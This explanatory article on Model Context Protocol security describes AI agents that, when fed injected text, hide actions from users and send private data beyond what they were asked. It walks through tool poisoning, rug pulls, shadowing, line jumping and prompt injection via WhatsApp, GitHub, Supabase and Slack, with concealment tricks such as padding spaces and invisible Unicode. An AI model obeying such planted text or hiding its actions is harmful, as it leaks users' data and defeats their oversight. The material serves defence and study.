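# Documented exploits of the Model Context Protocol: WhatsApp chat theft, remote code execution and unauthorised file access

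## How the Model Context Protocol connects an AI assistant to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on large language models to outside programs and data. An assistant that supports it can read a calendar, query a database or send a message without its developers having to write a separate connector for each service. Since April 2025, security researchers, and in some cases criminals, have used these connections to steal private messages, run commands on other people's computers and read files they had no right to. Some of the attacks exploit ordinary programming mistakes, while others work through text that the AI model reads and are hard to follow without knowing what each part of the system sends to the others.

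Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support in April. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, Anthropic donated the protocol in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A group of core maintainers decides which proposals enter the specification that sets the protocol's rules. In November 2026 they announced on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that new versions will come out every six months, with the next due on 30 March 2027.

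In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main development kits. Much of that is probably automated systems fetching the same package repeatedly, so it is a poor guide to the number of users. A better guide is Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which reports over 950 servers in Claude's directory, used by millions of people every day. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the protocol the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The agency also warned, as TechInformed reported, that adoption had outpaced the security model.

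### One request from start to finish

The protocol involves three pieces of software. The host is the application that runs the model for the user, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. An MCP client inside the host holds the connection to one MCP server. The MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to the model, and it can run on the user's machine or on the internet. A tool is a function that the server runs when the model calls it.

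Suppose a user wants an assistant to manage a messaging account. The user first adds a messaging server to the host's settings, entering a command that starts the program if the server is local, or a web address if it is remote. The user is already relying on whoever published the server, and has most likely read none of its code.

The host starts the program or contacts the address, and the MCP client asks for the list of tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the reply gives each tool a name, a description in plain language and a schema of the parameters it accepts. The messaging server might offer one tool that fetches recent messages and another that sends a message to a contact. The description and schema together form the tool description, which the server's author writes. The protocol does not check it against the tool's code. The author also chooses the server's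 name, and the maintainers warn that two servers may share a name and that clients should not use it to tell them apart.

A server may also attach annotations to a tool, such as a label marking it as read-only. The maintainers argued over how much clients should trust these annotations, and they describe their compromise on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Every annotation is a hint that clients must treat as untrusted by default, and each client decides how much weight to give it based on what it knows about the server.

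Next, the host places the tool descriptions in the model's context, the text the model works from when it writes its next words. The context can hold descriptions from several servers before the user has asked for anything, and they begin to influence the model before any tool runs. The security blog Embrace The Red concluded in *MCP* that merely enabling a tool hands control of the model to the server that supplied the description, though "control" is a strong word for this influence.

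Now the user asks whether Anna has answered about Saturday. The model cannot contact the messaging server itself, so it proposes a tool call, a short structured message with the name of a tool and the values to fill in. The host passes this to the MCP client, but it cannot independently check whether the proposal matches what the user wanted.

Many hosts then show an approval dialog, a window in which the user allows or refuses the call. If the window leaves out part of the call, or if the tool does something different from its description, a user who allows the call does so without fully knowing what it will do.

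After approval, the client sends the call, and the server runs the tool and returns its output. The host accepts the output as a true report of what happened and adds it to the context that holds the user's question and the tool descriptions. In this example, the output consists of messages that other people wrote, including Anna's answer and anything a stranger with the user's phone number sent. The model reads all of it and either answers the user or proposes another call, perhaps a reply to Anna.

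A server can also announce new or altered tools later, and the client then fetches the tool list again. The message flow that the Model Context Protocol maintainers drew up doesn't require the user to give new approval between the announcement and the updated list, though a host's developers can add that step.

### Why text from a stranger can act as an instruction

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text, and continues it. The host builds that sequence from its own standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and every tool output so far. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train their models to give the user's words more weight than words in a retrieved document, but this learned behaviour can fail. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, whereas a well-written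 database program sends a command and its data separately, so that the data cannot become a command whatever it contains.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this. The attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read but the user didn't write, and counts on the model to follow them. In the messaging example, a stranger sends a message asking the assistant for copies of the user's other chats. The user later asks for a summary of new messages. If the model follows the stranger's instructions, it proposes a call to the sending tool. The client and the server receive that call in the same form as any other.

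Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, compares the assistant to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Here, a stranger with no right to send messages from the user's account can trick the assistant into sending them. Willison's claim that "LLMs will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens" is less exact, because models ignore many planted instructions, and researchers can measure how many.

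Willison also warns about combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted instructions, and a means of exfiltration, which is moving data to a place the attacker can read. A messaging server offers all three by itself, because it reads private chats, brings in text from strangers, and can send messages. A server's developer can also write hostile text into a tool description, a technique known as tool poisoning, which researchers used in the WhatsApp demonstrations.

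### Local and remote connections

With the STDIO transport, the host starts the server as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that every command-line program has. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the client first launches the server. Adding a local server therefore lets the host run a program, normally with the user's permissions. Anyone who can alter the stored command can choose what runs, and people disagree about whether this is a flaw in the protocol.

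A remote server uses Streamable HTTP, in which each message is an ordinary web request to a single address, according to the Model Context Protocol page on transports. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, teaching material from a maker of security testing tools, explains that such a server is a web interface like any other and accepts requests from any program that can send them, not just AI assistants. Developers apparently miss this. An attacker may not need to fool a model to misuse a badly written server.

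A remote server usually has to identify the user's account, and MCP handles this with OAuth, a widely used sign-in standard. The host opens a sign-in service in a browser, the user logs in and agrees to the access, and the service sends a short-lived code back to the client. The client exchanges the code for a token, a string that it attaches to later requests as proof of permission. The server never receives the user's password. However, the client finds the sign-in service through data that the server publishes, so a malicious server can direct the client somewhere else.

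The first version of MCP had none of this. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traced the rules through the official change logs:

| Revision | Rules on sign-in |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; each developer decided |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for, so that a malicious server cannot obtain tokens meant for another service |
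| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves to sign-in services |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which service issued a sign-in response; the older method of registering clients is on its way out |

Dhamsania notes that a server from the first year may well still rely on that year's assumptions. The March 2025 specification, copied in *Model Context Protocol in OCaml*, also made sign-in optional. It advised against OAuth for STDIO servers, which were to take credentials from the environment instead (the settings a program receives when it starts). In practice, this often leaves passwords and access keys in a configuration file on the user's disk.

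Reports differ on whether sign-in is still optional. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the July 2026 revision mandates OAuth 2.1. Kale's *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026), written after the revision's release, describes the protocol as requiring no authentication by default. The official list of changes, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), has no entry that makes sign-in compulsory, which supports Kale's account. The revision probably lets a server operate without sign-in but requires any server that asks for it to use OAuth.

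### What the specification asks of hosts and servers

According to the overview in the Model Context Protocol specification, tools amount to arbitrary code execution. Hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before they run any tool or expose the user's data to a server. Users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it, and descriptions of a tool's behaviour count as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

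These rules are less binding than they sound. The same overview follows a convention, common in internet standards, that words like "must" carry their formal meaning only in capital letters, and its rule on consent uses a lower-case "must". The Model Context Protocol page on tools does use capitals, but for a recommendation that there SHOULD always be a human able to deny a call. A host that ran every call without asking would go against the spirit of both pages but break no capitalised requirement in either. The maintainers acknowledge in the overview that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", which leaves the job to whoever builds the host or the server.

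Servers MUST check the inputs they receive, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up their outputs. Clients SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before the call, to prevent exfiltration, and SHOULD check results before passing them to the model. Only the server is strictly required to clean tool output, and that requirement offers no protection when the server's author is the attacker. A legitimate server is also working as intended when it returns a stranger's message word for word, and it is unclear what cleaning a chat message would involve.

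### The revision of 28 July 2026

The maintainers describe the July 2026 revision as the largest since launch. Its main change made MCP stateless. Previously, a client and a remote server began with a handshake and then shared a session, and every later request had to include the session's identifier. Now each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, presents this mainly as a gain for companies that run servers at large scale, which seems right.

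Some of the changes do affect security. A server may now ask the user a question only while it is processing a request from the client. Earlier versions recommended this restriction but did not require it. "A user is never prompted out of nowhere," the maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog when they announced the release candidate.

The new check on sign-in responses addresses mix-up attacks. An MCP client may use many sign-in services, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to obtain a code issued by an honest one. The client therefore compares the issuer named in the response with the one it expected. McCaffrey, a core maintainer, writes that this closes an entire class of attacks. However, under the rule in the protocol's list of changes, sign-in services SHOULD include their name in the response, and clients MUST check the name only if it is present. A response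 with no name still passes, and the maintainers don't expect to have clients reject it until a future version.

Without sessions, a server that needs to keep track of something between calls gives the model a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Kale objects that a handle is a string in the conversation, so someone who can read or insert text there, for instance by prompt injection, could get hold of another user's handle and use it as a credential. The maintainers' guidance on tools advises servers to check on every call that the caller has a right to the handle, which would prevent a stranger from using a stolen one. But that guidance is explicitly non-binding, and a server without sign-in can't check who is calling, so anyone who has the handle can use it.

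The internet security company Akamai similarly concluded that the release candidate removed or reduced some long-standing risks in the protocol but gave application developers new responsibilities. Maxim Zavodchik, who directs threat research there, told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on how developers implement the specification. In one of Akamai's examples, an attacker starts a long-running task with a single lightweight request and then disconnects, leaving the server to do the resource-intensive work. Another example is MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers show interactive web pages inside the host. *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* (Pik, 2026) also singles out MCP Apps, along with the new handles and the retirement of Roots, a feature through which a client told a server which folders to work in.

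Akamai and Pik's employer, Backslash, both sell security products, and both published before the final version came out. Their lists predict where developers will make mistakes, and the predictions are plausible given how many developers made mistakes under the old rules. The older problem also remains, because none of the official changes alters how tool descriptions and tool outputs enter the model's context.

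### Five kinds of evidence

Reports of MCP attacks use a few terms from computer security. Remote code execution (RCE) means that an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine. A CVE number publicly identifies one software flaw. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

These reports use the word "exploit" for a wide range of events, and a headline about stolen chats may describe a proof of concept, in which researchers attack their own accounts and machines. A successful test proves that an attacker can reach the target, at least with that host and model on that date. It does not show how often the attack would work or whether a criminal has ever tried it.

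A disclosed flaw is a defect in a specific program that its finder has reported and its developer has usually confirmed. The disclosure is firm evidence of which versions had the defect and whether a fix exists, and anyone with an old version can normally check it. A flaw can have a CVSS severity score of 9 or more and no victims, because the score rates what an attacker could do.

Only a confirmed attack proves that someone outside a laboratory was exposed or harmed. The evidence may be a malicious package that people had installed, server logs, or an admission by the company involved. Even then, the number of victims and the amount of data taken are often guesses. There have probably been more attacks than are known, because users see little sign of it when a model secretly forwards a message.

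Researchers measure how often planted instructions work by running an agent against them many times in controlled tests. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. This allows a fair comparison between models or defences under the same conditions. However, the rate applies only to the attacks, tools and models tested, and a real attacker can keep rewriting the text until it works.

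Researchers can survey many deployed servers at once, by scanning their code or probing internet addresses, to find out how common a weakness is. The figures can overstate the danger, because automated scanners flag code that no attacker could reach, and a server that anyone can use without a password may hold only harmless information, such as weather data.

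## The WhatsApp demonstrations: stealing chats through a poisoned tool description

On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published a warning about the tool descriptions that MCP servers send to models. Its researchers had built a server with a tool for adding two numbers, connected it to the code editor Cursor, and got Cursor's agent to hand over private keys from the user's computer. Six days later they published a similar attack that stole chats from a WhatsApp account.

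### An adding tool that reads private keys

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a tool that adds two numbers but also accepts a side note, which was meant to carry stolen data. In the tool's description, below a one-line summary, the researchers instructed the model to read two files before using the tool and copy their contents into the note, claiming that the tool would not work otherwise. One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often contains passwords and access keys. The other was an SSH private key, which can let anyone who has it log in to other computers as the user. The researchers also told the model not to mention the files and to give the user a detailed explanation of how addition works.

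When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read both files and proposed a call with their contents in the note, which needed only the user's approval. The approval dialog showed a simplified view of the call that looked like an addition, and the key did not appear even in the expanded view.

Invariant Labs named this form of indirect prompt injection "tool poisoning". It works because the model receives the whole description while the user usually sees only a name and a short summary. The tool's code can be harmless. Here it returned the correct sum, so a scanner that looked only for malicious code might have found nothing wrong.

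Agent frameworks still copy tool descriptions word for word into the model's context, and the protocol sets no limit on their length or content, according to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (November 2026). The same is true of the smaller descriptions attached to each parameter, so an attacker can put instructions there too. Researchers have run controlled tests to measure whether models obey such instructions.

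### Shadowing and rug pulls

Invariant Labs ran another test with two servers connected to Cursor. A trusted server could send emails, and a hostile one offered the adding tool again with a different hidden passage. The passage contained a false claim that, for technical reasons, every email had to go to a certain address and the system would then forward it to the real recipient. When the user asked the agent to email someone, the agent sent the message to the attacker instead.

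This is tool shadowing, in which one server's tool description changes how the model uses another server's tools. The user never wanted to add anything, and the agent did not need to call the addition tool. The only trace was the wrong address in the email call. Shadowing is possible because descriptions from all the servers share one context, with nothing to stop text about one tool from affecting how the model uses another.

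The notice also describes the rug pull, in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Some hosts ask for approval when the user installs a server, but the server can send a different description the next time the host requests its tools. Invariant Labs compares this to a known problem with the Python Package Index, a public collection of Python software, where an attacker can upload a harmless package and add malicious code later.

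The company recommended that hosts show users the full description and mark which parts the model can see. It also recommended that hosts store a hash of each description, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Finally, it called for stricter control over data that passes between servers and suggested its own security product for this.

Invariant Labs called tool poisoning a critical vulnerability in MCP. Willison argued instead that the danger arises whenever someone gives a model tools and exposes it to untrusted text, with or without MCP. But he thought hosts could at least prevent rug pulls by showing users the original tool description and alerting them to any change. That seems right, and detecting a changed description is much easier than getting a model to ignore hostile text.

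### The fact-of-the-day attack

The WhatsApp attack used whatsapp-mcp, an open-source server that its developer had announced on the forum Hacker News on 31 March 2025. According to the announcement, *Show HN* (2025), the server connects to a personal account through the same interface as WhatsApp Web and stores the messages on the user's computer. An assistant can then search the messages and send new ones. The developer said nothing would go to the cloud unless users let their model access it through tools, so they would keep "full control and privacy".

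In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs connected Cursor to the WhatsApp server and to a hostile server of its own, which offered a random fact of the day. When the hostile server first started, it sent a harmless one-line tool description, which the user approved. The second time it started, it sent a very different description under the same tool name. Hosts at the time did not notify users of such changes.

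In the new description, the researchers instructed the model to send every outgoing WhatsApp message to a particular phone number, supposedly a proxy that would pass it on, and to put the real recipient's name in the text. If the model had already fetched the user's list of chats, it was to add that list to the message, supposedly to prove the user's identity. The researchers also specified a long run of spaces between the greeting and the stolen data. They ended by warning that the system would crash if the model did anything else, and asking it not to bother the user with such technical details.

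The user then asked the assistant to send someone a short greeting. The model called the genuine WhatsApp tool but entered the attacker's number as the recipient and put the chat list after the greeting. WhatsApp delivered the message to the attacker.

The hostile server only supplied a tool description. The model never called the fact-of-the-day tool, and the server received no data. Invariant Labs adds that such a server could switch descriptions only briefly, or only for certain users, which would make the attack hard to trace.

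The researchers report that they could easily steal the user's entire chat history, but only "when in context". The tool description only instructed the assistant to pass on the result of an earlier request for the chat list, so the attacker would get what the assistant had already fetched. That list seems to contain the latest message from each chat rather than whole conversations. If the user hadn't asked about any chats in that session, the attacker would get little more than the greeting, although it would be easy to write a description that requested more. The friend wouldn't receive the greeting unless the attacker forwarded it, so some victims would probably notice a problem.

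### Why encryption and sandboxing did not help

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read a message. But whatsapp-mcp works as one of the user's devices. It has to decrypt messages to store them and make them searchable, so the model reads them as ordinary text. When the model sends them to the attacker, WhatsApp encrypts them again for the attacker's phone, as it would for any other recipient.

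Sandboxing means running a program in a closed-off environment where it can't reach the user's files or other programs. Invariant Labs points out that this would not stop the attack, which relies entirely on the model following instructions. The hostile server only had to send the host a tool description, as every MCP server does, so a sandbox would have had nothing to block.

In *MCP Horror Stories* (2025), the software company Docker instead proposes isolating the WhatsApp MCP server, arguing that restricting the server's network access would stop it from messaging unauthorised phone numbers. This is doubtful, because such restrictions control which internet addresses a program can contact, and WhatsApp messages go through WhatsApp's own servers whoever the recipient is. Docker's other proposal, to inspect tool descriptions and tool calls before they go through, makes more sense. The phone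 number is still readable in the tool call, so a filter could, for example, reject any number that isn't in the user's contacts.

### What the user saw before approving

Cursor and Claude Desktop both asked the user to confirm each tool call, so in principle the user could have stopped the attack. A picture of the dialog published by Invariant Labs shows a phone number without a name, which is hard to check for anyone who relies on a contact list, and a message that appears to contain only the word "Hi". Spaces in the message had pushed the chat list off the right side of the screen, and Cursor hid the scrollbar that would have shown there was more text.

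Willison urged developers not to hide horizontal scrollbars, but noted that an attacker could tell the model to encode the messages first. The user would then see a string of meaningless characters, which is suspicious but doesn't reveal what is being stolen.

Some of these problems remained seven months later. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven hosts with four poisoned tools, including a version of the adding tool, for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding assistant, still made users scroll sideways to read the full values in a call. The researchers also warn of approval fatigue, where people shown many dialogs start to approve them without reading. They didn't measure this, but it is plausible, since people click through cookie notices in the same way.

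Only Cursor failed the adding-tool test outright. It let the tool read sensitive files once the user approved, without warning of the risk, according to a companion paper, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026). Claude Desktop, Cline and the coding assistant Continue blocked the attack. The remaining three hosts got a middle grade because they could allow the attack if the user had given them access to the files.

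Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. Some evidence supports this, since Claude Desktop and Claude Code got different grades with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the companion paper attributes the three successful defences to the model's refusal to read the files, not to any check by the host. Cursor used its default selection of models, so the model, the host or both could have caused its failure. If the model provides most of the protection, a user who switches models may lose it without any change in the dialogs.

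### An attack by message alone

On 9 April 2025, Invariant Labs updated its post with an attack on a user who had connected only the genuine WhatsApp server to Cursor. The attacker needed just the user's phone number.

The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions much like those in the poisoned description. When the assistant fetched the list of chats, the tool output included the message, and the model read it. The model then redirected the user's next outgoing message to the attacker and added the phone numbers of the user's recent contacts, which the researchers had targeted this time instead of chats.

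The researchers' original text did not work when they sent it as a message. The WhatsApp server returns chats as structured records, with labelled fields such as the latest message and its sender. The researchers therefore began their message with characters that imitated the end of such a record, so that the text that followed seemed to come from outside the message. They compare this to early SQL injection, an attack on databases in which someone fills in a form with text that closes the expected value and continues with a command. A model has no strict rules about where a value ends, so the imitation only has to be convincing.

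Even with this change, the researchers found the attack slightly harder than the one through a tool description. They offer two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. Developers may have trained the model to treat tool outputs as less authoritative than tool descriptions, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. Tool outputs also appear less prominently in the context, so the model may be less likely to follow them exactly.

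The message attack is arguably the more worrying of the two, because the user doesn't have to install anything from the attacker. Willison also asked that same day what would happen if someone sent such instructions in a WhatsApp message. whatsapp-mcp had no obvious bug to fix. Its documentation, copied in Archestra's *WhatsApp MCP server*, includes a warning that injected instructions could lead to the theft of private data. Other researchers have since attacked agents through the outputs of trusted tools for GitHub and other services.

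### How a demonstration became a "breach"

No one is known to have lost messages to either WhatsApp attack. Invariant Labs ran both in its own setup and did not report how many attempts it needed, how often they succeeded or which model Cursor was using. The company sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to publish the most alarming result. But it published the text of its poisoned descriptions so others could repeat the tests, and the later result with the adding tool in Cursor makes its account more credible.

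Some later accounts leave out these limits. Maheshwar (2025), in *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches*, writes that Invariant Labs "demonstrated" the WhatsApp attack, but puts it first in a list of breaches and describes an agent sending hundreds or thousands of messages. Dumbris (2026), in *The MCP Breach Timeline*, retells this list to promote a security tool. He presents the demonstration as an incident in which a malicious server stole hundreds of WhatsApp messages, though Invariant Labs' post gives no such number.

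Zealynx's *WhatsApp MCP tool poisoning attack*, an entry in a catalogue of AI security cases, describes the impact as "concrete and operational". PromptRiskDB, another catalogue, records harm to a user in a similar case involving stolen credentials, though it makes clear that researchers built the poisoned tool. Docker is more open about this. It presents its series as covering real-world incidents but admits that some entries are research, and argues that it doesn't matter whether attackers have used a method yet. That is reasonable advice for someone building a defence, but it doesn't help someone trying to count victims, and there are no known victims of either of these two attacks.

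### Descriptions that act before any call

The security firm Trail of Bits studied the same weakness and named it line jumping, because a hostile description reaches the model before the user has approved any tool call. *Jumping the line* describes a tool that supposedly provides information about the user's computer. Its description contains a false claim that the computer runs an unusual operating system, on which every command needs a certain prefix. The prefix is really a command that lets every account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home folder. The hosts and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools.

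Trail of Bits argues that this defeats two protections in MCP's design. A tool should be able to cause harm only when someone calls it, and the separate connection for each server should prevent one server from interfering with another. But the servers don't need to communicate directly, because the model passes the instructions from one to the other.

The claim that a server can attack before anyone uses it is a little too strong. The description can't change files by itself, and it does no damage until the model runs a command, which the user can still refuse. Trail of Bits replies that many code editors let users turn off approval for commands, and that people tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know well. A developer who needs help with an unfamiliar system is unlikely to notice that a command contains something extra. Trail of Bits calls this "human-as-the-rubber-stamp",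 and it applies even when the dialog shows the whole command.

Trail of Bits' next post, *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, describes a quieter attack. A hostile server offers what looks like a spelling and compliance checker. The tool's description contains instructions to wait until the words "thank you" appear, then call the tool with the whole conversation so far, including the outputs of other tools. The call sends all of this to the server. Unlike in the WhatsApp attacks, the model calls the hostile tool. A user might see the call in a dialog, but sending a long text to a spellchecker would not look very strange.

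According to Trail of Bits, a capable attacker might prefer this to taking over the computer, because running commands on someone's machine is easy to detect and the machine may hold little of value, especially if a company runs the assistant in an isolated environment. Planting a malicious server can also take a lot of work, which is wasted if the server is discovered. The attackers who hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, spent nearly two years on it. A trigger phrase reduces the risk of discovery by keeping the hostile tool inactive most of the time. The attacker could also replace "thank you" with a pattern such as a bank account number, so that the server receives only conversations worth stealing.

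Both posts describe proofs of concept and report no success rates or known victims. Trail of Bits recommends trust on first use, in which the host records a server's tools when the user first connects to it and raises an alert if a new tool appears or a description changes. This would have exposed the fact-of-the-day server on its second launch, but not the fake spellchecker, whose description was malicious from the start.

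### Microsoft's finance case

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described how a rug pull could work inside a company. In its example, a finance team uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants, to build an agent that helps its analysts with supplier invoices. The agent can look up approved suppliers and read the team's correspondence with them. It also uses an outside company's MCP server to check bank details. A manager approves that server, but nobody reviews its security.

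Later, a developer updates the server. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but the description now contains instructions to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to every check, supposedly to detect fraud. In some configurations, the new description takes effect without another approval. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices, which the analyst has permission to see, and sends the invoice summary with the bank details. The server returns a believable answer and forwards the invoice summary to the attacker.

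In this scenario the company may get no warning, because the agent has permission to take every step. Microsoft writes that the attack does not exploit a flaw in Copilot itself. It advises companies to treat tool descriptions like system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives an agent, and to review any change to them just as carefully. It also recommends human approval for sensitive actions and filters that inspect the data in outgoing tool calls. Such a filter could stop the invoices from leaving even if the model had followed the false instructions.

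It is harder to tell whether this has happened to anyone. Microsoft writes that the case reflects techniques "observed in 2026" against a growing range of business agents, and that it won't disclose details of any specific affected organisation. This suggests that its investigators have seen real attempts, but Microsoft doesn't say how many there were, when they happened or what anyone lost. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) presents the finance team as an example, which is the safest reading. Microsoft's post is better evidence of real-world use than the WhatsApp demonstrations, but it does not document an attack that outsiders can check.

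### Text that reviewers cannot see

Most of the proposed defences depend on someone reading the tool description. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, July 2026) examines a way to make part of it invisible. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a set of tag characters that correspond to ordinary letters. Its designers meant them for labelling the language of a text but later abandoned that use. The characters are still valid, but mainstream programs don't display them. An attacker can therefore follow a harmless sentence with text in tag characters, which the model receives but the user doesn't see.

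Rashidi built a hostile server that used eight techniques to place instructions in the model's context, and tested them against two simple defences. One was a filter that flagged text containing both a commanding phrase and a sensitive term, such as "password". The other was a simulated approval window for a person to read.

All eight techniques delivered their text to the model's context, and four got past the filter. One was a parameter description, worded as ordinary guidance, that called for the whole conversation, including any passwords. Another was a default setting that turned off safety restrictions. A third gave the hostile tool the same name as one the host already trusted, which required no instructions. An attentive person could still have spotted these three in the approval window, but not the fourth, which used invisible text.

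Rashidi also repeated the rug pull and confirmed that the protocol does not require a host to ask for approval again. The results were the same with three software libraries for building servers, but this agreement is limited evidence because two come from the same official development kit and the test mainly checks whether the libraries pass on text unchanged.

The study does not show that the invisible attack works from start to finish, because Rashidi did not test whether any model understands or obeys the tag characters and did not audit any host in real use. A host that removes these characters or shows a symbol in their place would not have this weakness, though Rashidi knows of no mainstream host that does either.

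The proposed fixes are fairly simple. An approval window should show exactly what the model will receive, with a visible mark for any character it can't display, much as web browsers show an empty box. The host should also store a hash of the approved description and ask for approval again if it changes. These measures would expose invisible text and alert users to rug pulls, but they would not stop the attack that used a WhatsApp message to steal contacts. That message's instructions arrived in a tool output, after the user had approved a genuine server whose description never changed.

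## Demonstrations in which a trusted tool returned the attack

In the second WhatsApp demonstration, the user's own messaging server delivered the hostile text to the model, so the attacker did not need a server. Less than seven weeks later, Invariant Labs did much the same through GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. Other researchers have since used a customer database, a team chat and an error tracker. In nearly all of these cases, the servers worked as their developers intended, and the hostile text came from outsiders who could write somewhere the model would later read.

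### A public issue that exposed private repositories

GitHub stores code in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can open an issue in a public repository to report a bug or suggest an improvement. A pull request proposes a change to the code, and in a public repository everyone can read it. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and open pull requests. The server works through the user's own account, as heise online explains in *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, so the agent can also read the user's private repositories.

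For Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up an account with one public repository, a Pac-Man game, and several private ones containing personal projects and sensitive information. They then opened an issue in the public repository, as any stranger could have done. In it, they praised the game, regretted that its author was not better known, and suggested reading the README in each of the author's repositories and adding a chapter about the author. Willison quotes part of the issue in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

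The user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the hostile issue, fetched files from the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request for the game. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

Unlike the text in the WhatsApp attacks, the issue contained no invented technical rules and no warning that the system would crash. An agent might properly take any of the actions it listed. The harm came only from copying private information to a public place, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests had little reason to refuse. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner similarly argue that training can't anticipate the security needs of every setting. They add that many off-the-shelf detectors for prompt injection fail to catch the attack. They published a full record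 of the agent's run but no success rate.

In August 2025 GitHub (2025) added a free scanner to its server that checks tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens. GitHub presented it as a defence against issues and comments that trick agents into pasting credentials. The scanner should help against theft of access keys, but it would probably not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, because the salary exposed in that attack doesn't look like a credential.

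### A support ticket and a whole database

In mid-2025 the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a developer who used Cursor with the MCP server of Supabase, which provides databases for apps. Willison (2025) describes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A business stores customer messages in its database, and an attacker submits a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. When the developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, Cursor's agent reads the attacker's ticket, fetches private data from elsewhere in the database and writes it into the ticket, where the attacker can see it.

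Supabase databases use rules called row-level security to limit which records each user may see. The attacker had only an ordinary customer's rights, so these rules would have stopped them from reading the private data directly. But Cursor's agent connected through a role with elevated access, to which the rules do not apply, and the attacker used the agent's access to reach the data.

Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It also objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced", though it conceded that the server had operated with higher privileges in this case. Both descriptions are accurate. The database enforced its rules, but the agent's role was exempt from them, so the private data still ended up in the ticket.

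Supabase was more open about its defences. Its engineers had wrapped database query results in warnings telling the model not to follow any commands inside them. They tested these warnings on less capable models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with using a second model to detect dangerous content. The company said this reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Supabase therefore advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live data of real customers), and to use a test database or anonymised records instead. This would work because the agent would have no access to the live data. However, Supabase admits that many people who build apps by prompting an AI have no separate test database or security team, so those most at risk are probably the least likely to follow the advice. Supabase did not host an MCP server at the time. It does now, and the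 first step in its setup instructions is to read about the risks.

### Link previews that carry data out of Slack

When someone posts a link in Slack, the workplace chat app usually fetches the page to show a preview, which is called unfurling. An attacker can use this by getting an agent to post a link to the attacker's website with private information written into the address. Slack then requests that address, and the attacker's server records it without anyone clicking the link.

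Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes two such attacks through a Slack server that Anthropic published as an example when it introduced MCP. In one, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse a source code file in which the researcher had hidden instructions in invisible Unicode characters. The agent took an API key, a kind of password for programs, from a settings file and posted it to Slack as part of a link. This attack showed a model obeying invisible text, which Rashidi's study of such text in tool descriptions, a year later, did not test. According to Embrace The Red, Anthropic does not consider this behaviour a security vulnerability.

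In the other attack, a user asked Claude Desktop to summarise a document and post the summary for their team. The document contained instructions to read the latest message in another Slack channel and include it in a link. The agent did so, and the message appeared in the researcher's web server logs.

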